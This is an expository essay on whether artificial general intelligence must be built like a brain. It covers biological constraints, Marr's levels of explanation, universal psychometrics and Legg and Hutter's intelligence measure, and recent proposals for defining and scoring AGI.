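# Must an artificial general intelligence be built like a brain?

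## The question, and what "biologically constrained" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can solve or learn a very wide range of problems, and researchers usually judge that range against what humans can do. The best-known general intelligence, human intelligence, comes from a brain, so people disagree about how closely an artificial one must, or should, follow the brain's design. Yamakawa (2021) wrote in *The whole brain architecture approach* that even if AGI in machines "does not need to be bound by biological constraints", a brain-like architecture could still be "an agreed-upon milestone" on the way to it.

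A biological constraint is a requirement that an artificial system share some stated feature of living brains. A brain-like architecture is a design whose parts and connections correspond to the regions and pathways of a brain. Hiroshi Yamakawa works at the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative in Tokyo, which since 2015 has promoted building human-like AGI by learning from the architecture of the entire brain. He sets aside the necessity claim, that no system can be generally intelligent unless it meets some biological constraint. He instead makes the milestone claim, that building a brain-like system is a useful and recognisable step towards AGI whether or not AGI must be brain-like.

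Yamakawa grants the first half without arguing for it. The only support is a citation of *The Measure of All Minds*, a 2017 book by José Hernández-Orallo, who uses "machine kingdom" for the set of all interactive systems, biological or artificial. The missing argument matters because the case for the milestone depends on which biological feature, if any, an AGI needs, although "even if" implies that the milestone stands either way. If an AGI needed living cells, a brain-like architecture written in software could never become one, however faithful it was. If it needed the brain's architecture, any way of building an AGI would involve reaching Yamakawa's milestone. If it needs nothing biological, the milestone requires a separate justification, and Yamakawa's is that the brain narrows an otherwise enormous space of possible designs.

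For the second half, Yamakawa cites, among other works, *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), from the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues urge AI developers to study the brain, but they treat biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", because all that matters to an engineer is what works. Their argument is a good reason to look at brains for ideas but a weaker reason to expect developers to agree on a brain-like system as a milestone, and Yamakawa writes only that they could agree on one.

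### Necessary, sufficient, useful

People who argue about brains and AI are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether a system must be brain-like to be generally intelligent (necessity), whether being brain-like would be enough (sufficiency), or whether brain-likeness helps people build such a system (usefulness). Flight shows that these questions can have different answers. Feathered wings are not necessary for flight, since a blimp has none, and they are not sufficient, since an ostrich has them and cannot fly. An engineer designing a glider could still learn a good deal by watching how a gull holds its wings.

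*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, flatly denies that a general intelligence must be built like a brain. It argues that computer science, and later AI, made much of their progress without following neuroscience. This history is mainly evidence about how useful neuroscience is to AI, and it counts against necessity only to the extent that the resulting machines are generally intelligent.

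The claim that a brain-like design is sufficient for general intelligence gets less attention, and it is false in its general form. A maggot has living neurons, a nervous system and a body that it grew up in, but it is not a general intelligence. The claim is worth discussing only for a copy of the human brain that is detailed enough. Even then, Yamakawa allows that something may still be missing when software versions of all the brain's mechanisms seem to work together.

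The usefulness claim has the most distinguished supporters. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, call neuroscience a long-standing and essential driver of progress in AI and ask for more investment in research combining the two. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of today's AI methods. Hassabis and colleagues say that studying the brain can help in two ways. It can suggest new algorithms, and it can show which existing ones deserve more work, since a method that performs poorly in machines but turns out to be central to the brain is probably worth more engineering effort. They also describe the human brain as the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, though this proof shows only that one design works and doesn't establish how many others could.

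### The machines, and where they came from

A neural network is a program made of many simple nodes that pass numbers to one another. Each node multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function *f* to the sum, so its output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ). The nodes are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. To train the network, a developer runs it on examples and measures the error in its output. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights store what the network has learned.

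A transformer is a type of neural network that dates from 2017. It cuts a text into words or pieces of words, turns each piece into a list of numbers and tags it with its position. A step called attention then scores how strongly every pair of pieces is related, and the scores determine how much information each piece takes from the others. After many such layers, the network predicts the next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Earlier recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carried an internal state forward, somewhat as a brain does. According to the essay in The Transmitter, transformers have no recurrent connections and do not continuously track time, and the lengthening text serves as their working memory. Most network operations multiply activity by stored weights, but attention multiplies two sets of activity by each other, which is awkward to do with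 neurons.

A large language model is a very large network, now nearly always a transformer, that has learned to predict the next piece of text from an enormous amount of writing. ChatGPT runs on one. Developers usually train such models further with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. One family of these methods, temporal-difference learning, updates its estimates after every step instead of waiting for the final result. It keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the future reward to expect from each situation *s*, and at each step computes an error, δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation and γ, usually a little below one, discounts later rewards. If the step turns out better than estimated, δ is positive and the estimate for the earlier situation goes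 up. Hassabis and colleagues trace the method to research on animal conditioning, particularly the finding that animals come to value a signal that only predicts another signal.

That debt is typical of how the two fields began. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logical switch, and two years later John von Neumann's plan for the modern digital computer cited only their paper. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* describes later links: Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that use strengthens neural pathways, Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, which learned by adjusting weights, and recordings from the visual cortex of cats, which later shaped the networks that recognise objects in images. Backpropagation was not directly based on neuroscience, though cognitive scientists were among the first to see its importance. By 2017 Hassabis and colleagues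 found contact between the fields much less common, and the transformer widened the distance. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an October interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, still has "divergent paths" as its theme. It suggests that AI is likelier to help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience might help AI later. However, a citation analysis published a day earlier, The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), found the connection real and gaining momentum. The leading designs may have drawn apart more than the research did.

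### Where a constraint can apply

"Biologically constrained" can mean at least five things. The system might have to be made of living material. It might have to use some mechanism of living cells, such as the spike, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals. It might need the brain's architecture of regions and pathways, or the brain's cognitive functions, such as memory for single events. Or it might need a body and a period like childhood in which to learn to use it.

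The usual way to sort such features comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that understanding any complex information-processing system requires three levels of explanation: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. A shopkeeper adding on paper computes the same thing as a pocket calculator, but with a different procedure and entirely different hardware. The shopkeeper works in decimal digits and carries from column to column, while the calculator typically handles the digits in binary code. Marr thought neuroscientists were paying too much attention to hardware. A blog post, *In memorial of David C.Marr*, illustrates his complaint with someone who studies only a bird's feathers to learn how it flies and ignores aerodynamics.

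Living material clearly belongs to the hardware level. Spikes are harder to place, because silicon can also produce them. The first version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, handles this better because it has four levels and separates the mechanisms that carry out a procedure from the hardware that realises them. The mechanisms of real neurons are complex. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the more the body stretches, and reports that a modern network needs five to eight layers of nodes to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Engineers can borrow from these mechanisms without putting living material in the machine. In preliminary work from 2024, Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University programmed artificial neurons to fire at different rates and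 found that their networks learned better.

Architecture belongs mostly to the level of procedure, because the wiring determines which information is combined, and in what order. Researchers have to judge how finely to copy it. Yamakawa chooses groups of near-identical neurons within one region as the smallest unit, considering large organs such as the neocortex and hippocampus too coarse a division to recreate what the brain does, and the chemistry inside each neuron too demanding to model.

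Cognitive functions belong to Marr's top level and are the loosest constraint, since any procedure on any hardware may satisfy them. Hassabis and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games at expert level. The network stored some of its past experience and replayed it offline to learn from it again, an idea taken from theories of how the hippocampus and the neocortex work together in memory. A shared name is a weaker guarantee of similarity. Hassabis and colleagues count attention in translation programs among the ideas that neuroscience inspired, while the essay in The Transmitter objects that attention in a transformer is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by the word. Both can be right, because an idea that came from neuroscience can change as it is developed in AI.

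Body and development have no obvious place in Marr's scheme. Marr's co-author Poggio later tried to make room for development. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio added learning and development as a level above computation, and evolution above that. Poggio's reason was that someone who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can reproduce the ability in a machine without knowing which procedure the system ends up with. Two colleagues quoted in the paper were unconvinced. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational, algorithmic and mechanical levels, and Joel Leibo doubted that learning and evolution are levels in the same sense. Nishihara's version seems more useful here, because a demand that AGI "develop like a child" could mean that it must face a child's learning problem, use a child's learning procedure, or grow actual tissue.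 A body mainly changes the computational level, by changing which problems the system has to solve.

The levels also affect one another. According to Marr and Poggio, the problem determines the computation and the available hardware limits the mechanisms, while the choice of procedure depends on both. Some of the brain's procedures may therefore be workarounds for slow, noisy cells, and a developer using fast chips may not need them. This is a good argument for the policy of Hassabis and colleagues, who take lessons from the top two levels and leave the hardware to engineers, but it assumes that brains compute. Two neuroscientists and a philosopher were still debating that assumption in *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), a December podcast episode from The Transmitter.

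### Four systems compared

A spiking chip, a transformer, a brain emulation and a humanoid robot can each seem brain-like or human-like, and each meets different constraints.

| System | Living material | Cell mechanism | Brain architecture | Cognitive functions | Body and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking chip | No | Yes, in part | Only if its network copies one | Depends on the network | No |
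| Transformer | No | Only weighted connections | No | Some, by other means | No |
| Brain emulation | No | Yes, in simulation | Yes | Yes, if it works | Only with a simulated or robotic body |
| Humanoid robot | No | Not usually | Not usually | Some | A body, but rarely a childhood |

Spiking chips belong to neuromorphic computing, the design of hardware and software modeled on nerve cells. Much of their appeal is efficiency. The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026) presents the approach as a way to speed up AI and brain simulations and cut their energy use, and the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, is an attractive benchmark. A spiking chip could run a network whose layout does not resemble the brain's.

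A brain emulation simulates a whole brain in enough detail to behave as the original does. Yamakawa thinks an emulation would very possibly reproduce human-like intelligence if neuroscientists could fully work out the physical processes, but they cannot yet observe whole-brain activity in enough detail. An emulation would also start with the results of development it never went through. The robot is nearly the reverse case, because it has arms and legs but its controller may be an ordinary neural network.

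None of the four contains living material, though such machines are possible. Quanta Magazine reports that Mattia Gazzola's team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is attaching biological neurons to artificial components. Such a device could meet the strictest constraint in the table without having any of the brain's regions.

Anyone who makes the necessity claim has to say which column they mean, because different machines would refute different versions of it. A working emulation of a human brain would refute the claim that general intelligence needs living material, but not the claim that it needs the brain's architecture. A generally intelligent transformer would refute both claims.

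## The machine kingdom and tests meant for any kind of mind

A generally intelligent transformer would refute the claim that general intelligence needs the brain's architecture, but only if people could agree that the transformer was generally intelligent. A test designed around humans is a poor way to settle that, because a machine might fail it for being unlike a person or pass it by imitating one. José Hernández-Orallo and the computer scientist David Dowe have tried since the late 1990s, at first separately, to design tests that assume nothing about what kind of thing is taking them.

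### What belongs to the kingdom

In a 2012 technical report, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda define the machine kingdom as "any kind of individual or collective, either artificial, biological or hybrid". They used the phrase again in the subtitle of their article *Universal psychometrics* (2014). In the *Preface* to *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo adds that the system must be interactive. The kingdom includes a chatbot, a dog, a swarm of robots and a surgeon with a search engine, but not a printed encyclopedia, because it isn't interactive.

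Hernández-Orallo and Dowe defended classifying animals as machines in a 2011 article in The Conversation, *Mammals machines and mind games*, where they argued that a test able to measure any machine could also measure any animal, including humans. They relied on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an idealised computer, the Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that proceeds by definite steps. The argument also assumes that whatever an animal's brain does to produce behaviour is a calculation of this kind. Someone who doubts that brains compute can reject the argument and still accept the classification, because the definition of the machine kingdom includes biological systems.

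Psychometrics is the measurement of people's mental abilities and traits. Universal psychometrics aims to do the same for the whole machine kingdom, which includes living things as particular cases. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*. Nobody knows whether machines have anything similar, which is one of the new questions that universal psychometrics covers.

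### Why IQ tests fail for machines

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI developers to give their programs IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that someone had already done this. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe had presented a program that scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It was about 960 lines of Perl, and a third-year undergraduate had written it with a quarter of a semester's work.

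The program handled only a few types of question. It checked each number series for one familiar pattern after another: a constant difference, a constant ratio, squares, cubes, Fibonacci numbers, and mixtures such as 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2. To find a missing prefix or suffix, it searched a list of 25,143 words. Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score of a random guess on everything else, including pictures and "find the odd one out".

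Nobody thinks this program was intelligent, and its makers built it to show that IQ tests are unsuitable for machines. A short test works for people because those who are good at number series are usually good at many other things. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that this assumes the person taking the test is not just a collection of specialised routines for answering IQ questions. That is true of a human, or even an ape, but a programmer can easily build a machine that is just such a collection. A high IQ score therefore doesn't show whether a machine is generally intelligent or only has such routines.

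An IQ score also compares a person with a population, and machines have no suitable population. As Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out, a machine can have any behaviour that a computer can produce, so the idea of an average machine makes no sense. Psychologists can call a question hard because most people get it wrong, but a programmer could write a program that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones. A test made of questions that current machines can't answer would resemble a CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs, and testers would have to replace it whenever AI improved.

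Hernández-Orallo had already tried to remove the dependence on a population. His C-test, published with Minaya-Collado in 1998, consisted of letter sequences whose difficulty he calculated from the shortest program that generates each one. The sequence *a, d, g, j*, which continues with *m*, has a complexity of 9, while *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, which continues with *g*, has a complexity of 12. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ test scores. It later turned out that the Perl program could also do slightly better than people on the C-test. Calculating the difficulty meant that the test no longer depended on a population, but specialised routines could still do well on it.

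### One task, many interfaces

A universal test gives every kind of subject the same task, which consists of a problem and a way of scoring it. It adapts only the interface, through which the subject receives information and rewards and gives its answers. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) begins with human examples. One is Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People thought she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. Blinking let other people recognise her intelligence but did not increase it.

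A fair interface must neither add information about the task nor hide any. Suppose a rat runs through a maze while a program receives the same maze as a list of connections. Marking the correct route in the list would add information, and leaving out a passage would hide some. The interface can be a bijection, a one-to-one translation that lets anyone recover the original exactly. A bijection can still be unfair, because an encrypted maze also contains all the original information, and a subject that failed it might only be bad at breaking codes. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say the translation needs further constraints because it can itself require computation. Even two fair interfaces can produce different scores. People typically do much better on an exercise shown as a picture than on the same exercise shown as a string of characters.

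The tester therefore has to look for the interface that suits each subject best. For a fixed channel, such as a screen, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write this as

*U*(π, *M*, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of lim (τ → ∞) Υ(π, *M*, θ, τ)

Here π is the subject, *M* is the class of tasks, and θ is one combination of speed and resolution from the set Θ of possible combinations. Υ is the subject's score after a testing time τ. The final score *U* is the best score the subject would reach at any speed and resolution if the test could go on forever. Speed matters because plants react far more slowly than animals, while the chimpanzee Ayumu can note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, an exposure so short that many people struggle to catch even one.

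No real test can try every combination of task, configuration and length of time, so the tester uses each result to choose the next trial. After a good score, the tester can try a harder task, and after a poor one, an easier task or a different configuration. High scores are much more informative than low ones, because a low score may be due to the wrong configuration. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that testers can never be sure they have found the right configuration, and with some animals the search has taken decades. A poor result from an unfamiliar machine is therefore weak evidence that machines of its kind cannot be intelligent.

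### Legg and Hutter's measure

A universal test still needs tasks, and Legg and Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that includes every task a computer could simulate. They start from an informal version: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats.

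One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. The player wins a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. The tester doesn't need to explain the goal in words, because the player can learn it from the rewards, just as a dog can learn a trick from a trainer's treats.

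The formal measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over all μ in *E*

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
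- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Unequal weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure, since the theorem concerns averages that count all problems equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*²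 − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will on average do better than one that doesn't.

The definition doesn't refer to what the agent is made of or how it works, and Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be a human pressing buttons on a keyboard. Its ranking of simple agents looks sensible. A program that acts at random ranks near the bottom. A basic learner, which keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, ranks above both the random program and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which performs superbly in one complex environment but cannot exploit even trivial patterns in the others.

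### How much the weights matter

The ranking is less sensible in other cases. One example is a world with only three environments, whose complexities are 2, 4 and 6 bits. Agent A earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two. Agent B earns half the reward in the simplest environment and the full reward in the other two.

| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
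|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 6 bits | 0.015625 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.015625 |
| Sum | | | | 0.25 | about 0.203 |

A scores higher than B, even though it is useless in two of the three environments. A plain average would give A about 0.33 and B about 0.83. A is as narrow as Deep Blue, but it gets a high score because its one skill belongs to the simplest environment, while Deep Blue gets a low score because its one skill belongs to a complex one. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) raise nearly the same difficulty in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*. They doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

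Agent A is contrived. The real sum covers infinitely many environments, and an agent that mastered one simple environment would probably earn something in others. Still, the example shows that the ranking of two agents can depend as much on the weights as on the agents. Occam's razor is a good reason to expect simple explanations to be true, but it is not obviously a reason to give hard problems so little weight in a test.

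The choice of reference machine causes a related difficulty, because the length of the program describing an environment, and so the environment's complexity, depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine can add no more bits than the length of a program that lets the new machine imitate the old one. In the toy case, one extra bit is enough to change the winner. If another reference machine needs 3 bits instead of 2 for the simplest environment, A's score falls to 0.125 and B's to about 0.141. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but acknowledge that they have no elegant solution. This weakens their claim that the measure is free of human bias, because a human still has to choose the machine.

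The most common technical complaint is that nobody can compute the measure, since no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter agree, but reply that they have given a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but mathematicians use the definition to build better practical tests. A tester could do the same here by sampling environments and replacing *K* with something computable, such as Leonid Levin's *Kt*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Legg returned to the problem with Veness in *An approximation of the universal intelligence measure* (2012). Legg and Hutter's reply seems sufficient, but it leaves open whether an approximate version would measure intelligence well.

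### The anYnt experiment

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), part of the anYnt project (short for "anytime universal intelligence"), aimed for a test that would work on any biological or artificial system, present or future, at any speed and any level of ability. The tester should be able to stop the test at any moment and get a rough score, which would become more accurate with more time. The paper also restricted the test environments. The subject's actions must affect its rewards, and random behaviour should earn about zero, so that no subject scores well just because an environment gives rewards easily.

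In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) then gave a simplified version to 20 people and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning program. Q-learning keeps its estimates of future reward in a table, with one entry for every action in every situation. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

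Each exercise took place on a small network of cells. The subject moved from cell to cell, and so did two figures called Good and Evil. Both repeated a fixed sequence of moves, with Good leaving positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil leaving negative ones. The subject could see the whole network but had to work out which figure was which and where each would go next. The seven exercises ranged from 3 cells and 20 steps to 9 cells and 80 steps. The full test had 350 steps and was meant to take a person about 20 minutes.

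The program received a description of each cell's contents. The people saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones would have revealed which figure was Evil, breaking the rule against adding information.

Rewards ran from −1 to 1. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.506). Both did worse as the movement patterns became more complex, and the correlation between complexity and reward was stronger for Q-learning (−0.444) than for the people (−0.257).

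Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the test, which they thought was not general enough, rather than conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university lecturer. Q-learning had some help, because the researchers had chosen its two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions on random environments, while the people had no comparable preparation. But the researchers considered the choice of environments the more basic problem. Drawing environments according to Legg and Hutter's weights produces mostly simple patterns, and rarely a world in which knowledge builds up or other agents respond.

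According to their 2012 account of the test, the environments were simple enough for Q-learning to capture in its table with some success. Each exercise was independent of the others, so people could not use what they had learned in earlier ones. Good and Evil never reacted to anything, there was no noise, and the test did not involve social skills.

The pilot study tested only twenty people, and a difference that isn't significant doesn't prove that two groups are equal. But a good test of general intelligence should have separated people from Q-learning by a wide margin. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later wrote that the prototype could still be a universal test even though it did not measure intelligence properly. This seems right, since the interfaces worked and the tasks were at fault. Yet the test was meant to avoid using humans as the standard, and the researchers knew that the tasks were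 at fault only because they were already sure that people are more intelligent than Q-learning.

### From one score to a set of abilities

Part of the trouble is that a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe a very intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They call a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex. They still base each environment's weight on its complexity, because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor.

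Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave complex environments more weight and proposed a test that adapts to the subject's level. The test estimates how far the subject can get as complexity and speed increase, rather than averaging its results over all environments. In the toy case, B would score higher under this approach because it earns the full reward at 4 and 6 bits, where A earns nothing.

Hernández-Orallo's later work moves further away from a single weighted sum. His paper *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* is subtitled "from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement", and his 2017 book has chapters on difficulty and on how abilities are related. A task score records how a system did on one set of problems, while a measure of ability estimates how hard a problem of a certain kind the system can solve, so it should also help predict results on untried problems. He was one of the many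 co-authors of the paper on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, but he remarks on his website that BIG-bench measures only performance, although the paper's title refers to capabilities.

This became Hernández-Orallo's main line of research in 2025 and 2026. He and his co-authors published *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* in *Nature* and *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* in *Communications of the ACM*. In November 2025 he gave a talk at Stanford on eleven things not to measure in AI. Scoring abilities separately avoids the problem with agents A and B, because nobody has to combine the results from all environments using one set of weights. Someone still has to choose which abilities to include, and that choice could bring back a human bias.

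The tester must also decide whether to count what a subject can do now or what it could learn to do. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2013) observe in *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* that people usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become. A young child, for example, can do little but learns fast. Legg and Hutter would count that learning, because they take intelligence to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. AGI is usually understood as a system that can solve *or* learn to solve a very wide range of problems, which leaves the choice open.

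### Defining a mind and building one

A definition that includes any kind of mind does not show that every kind can be built. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues defined the machine kingdom to include all interactive systems, but they did not find intelligence in all its regions. The highest scorer on Legg and Hutter's scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in, favours the simple ones and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward. To do this it would need the value of *K*, so no computer could run it.

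The reply is that a definition only has to specify what would count as success. Legg and Hutter set no conditions on what goes on inside an agent, and would count even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. On this view, anyone defending the necessity claim has to argue that no machine unlike a brain could perform well across a wide range of environments. That is a claim about the world, so it can't be defended by saying that such a machine isn't *really* intelligent.

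Legg and Hutter describe one result that would support such a claim. Suppose someone proved that no feasible machine could score above a certain level, and then found that humans do. Humans would then have some element that no computer can reproduce and that makes a practical difference to their abilities. This would rule out human-level general intelligence in ordinary software, though it would not show that the element was living tissue. Legg and Hutter knew of no such result in 2007.

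*The Measure of All Minds* therefore supports only part of what Yamakawa takes from it. The research behind the book gives good reasons for leaving biology out of the definition of general intelligence, but whether an AGI without biological constraints is possible depends on what actual machines can do.

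## Whether human intelligence should define generality

Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out biology and covers every environment that a computer could simulate. But people who ask whether AGI is near usually mean a machine that can do what people can do. This makes humans the standard again, and it may seem to imply that an AGI must also be built like a brain.

A definition of artificial general intelligence can require a machine to match human abilities without requiring it to work as humans do. Similarly, someone can want a dishwasher to get plates as clean as hand-washing does without wanting it to have hands. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same cognitive mechanisms.

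People can define AGI by human abilities without accepting that it must be built like a brain. That claim is about mechanism, and to establish it they would also have to show that only a brain-like mechanism can produce those abilities.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists built this theory from a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, co-wrote the paper.

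Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten domains and made each worth 10 points. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a connected passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
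| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold a list of digits in mind and update it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retain the gist of a story | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Produce ideas quickly, and recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
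| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The web page that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition lists no scores after GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still uses the 2025 figures. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so GPT-5's 57 no longer describes the company's best model. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He thought that only long-term memory storage still needed a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering would close the other gaps.

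This definition mostly specifies what a system must be able to do, not how it must be built. It does not require a body, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out the theory's physical and sensory abilities, such as touch, smell and coordinated movement. It does, however, constrain how a system handles memory. Developers often make up for a model's inability to store new memories by giving it a very long text to work from, or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and deny that they can replace an integrated memory. They instead suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience, which is closer to how a brain learns.

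Their objection is partly practical, since long texts take a lot of computation to process and the method fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. That is a fair reason to mark a system down today. But if a search tool and a good set of notes ever let a machine remember a year's work as well as a person does, it should get full marks under a definition that constrains only the target, because marking it down would constrain the mechanism.

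The choice of domains raises the problem that IQ tests had. Factor analysis shows how abilities vary between people, not which abilities a mind needs. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would have been rare among the people who took those tests. Adding up the scores also hides such gaps. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) points out that a system with 90% on speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything new. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to the plain average. If the testers instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

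*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies one advantage of their list. Psychologists settled its structure before the argument about AI began, so nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing how a favourite model did. The paper also finds two gaps in the definition, which leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough and tests coverage of many domains rather than transfer to unfamiliar conditions.

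### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, propose a different list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

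Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are kept private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party checks the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty and draw up a profile. The paper shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. Good tests do not yet exist for many of the faculties, and Burnell and colleagues name metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition as the largest gaps.

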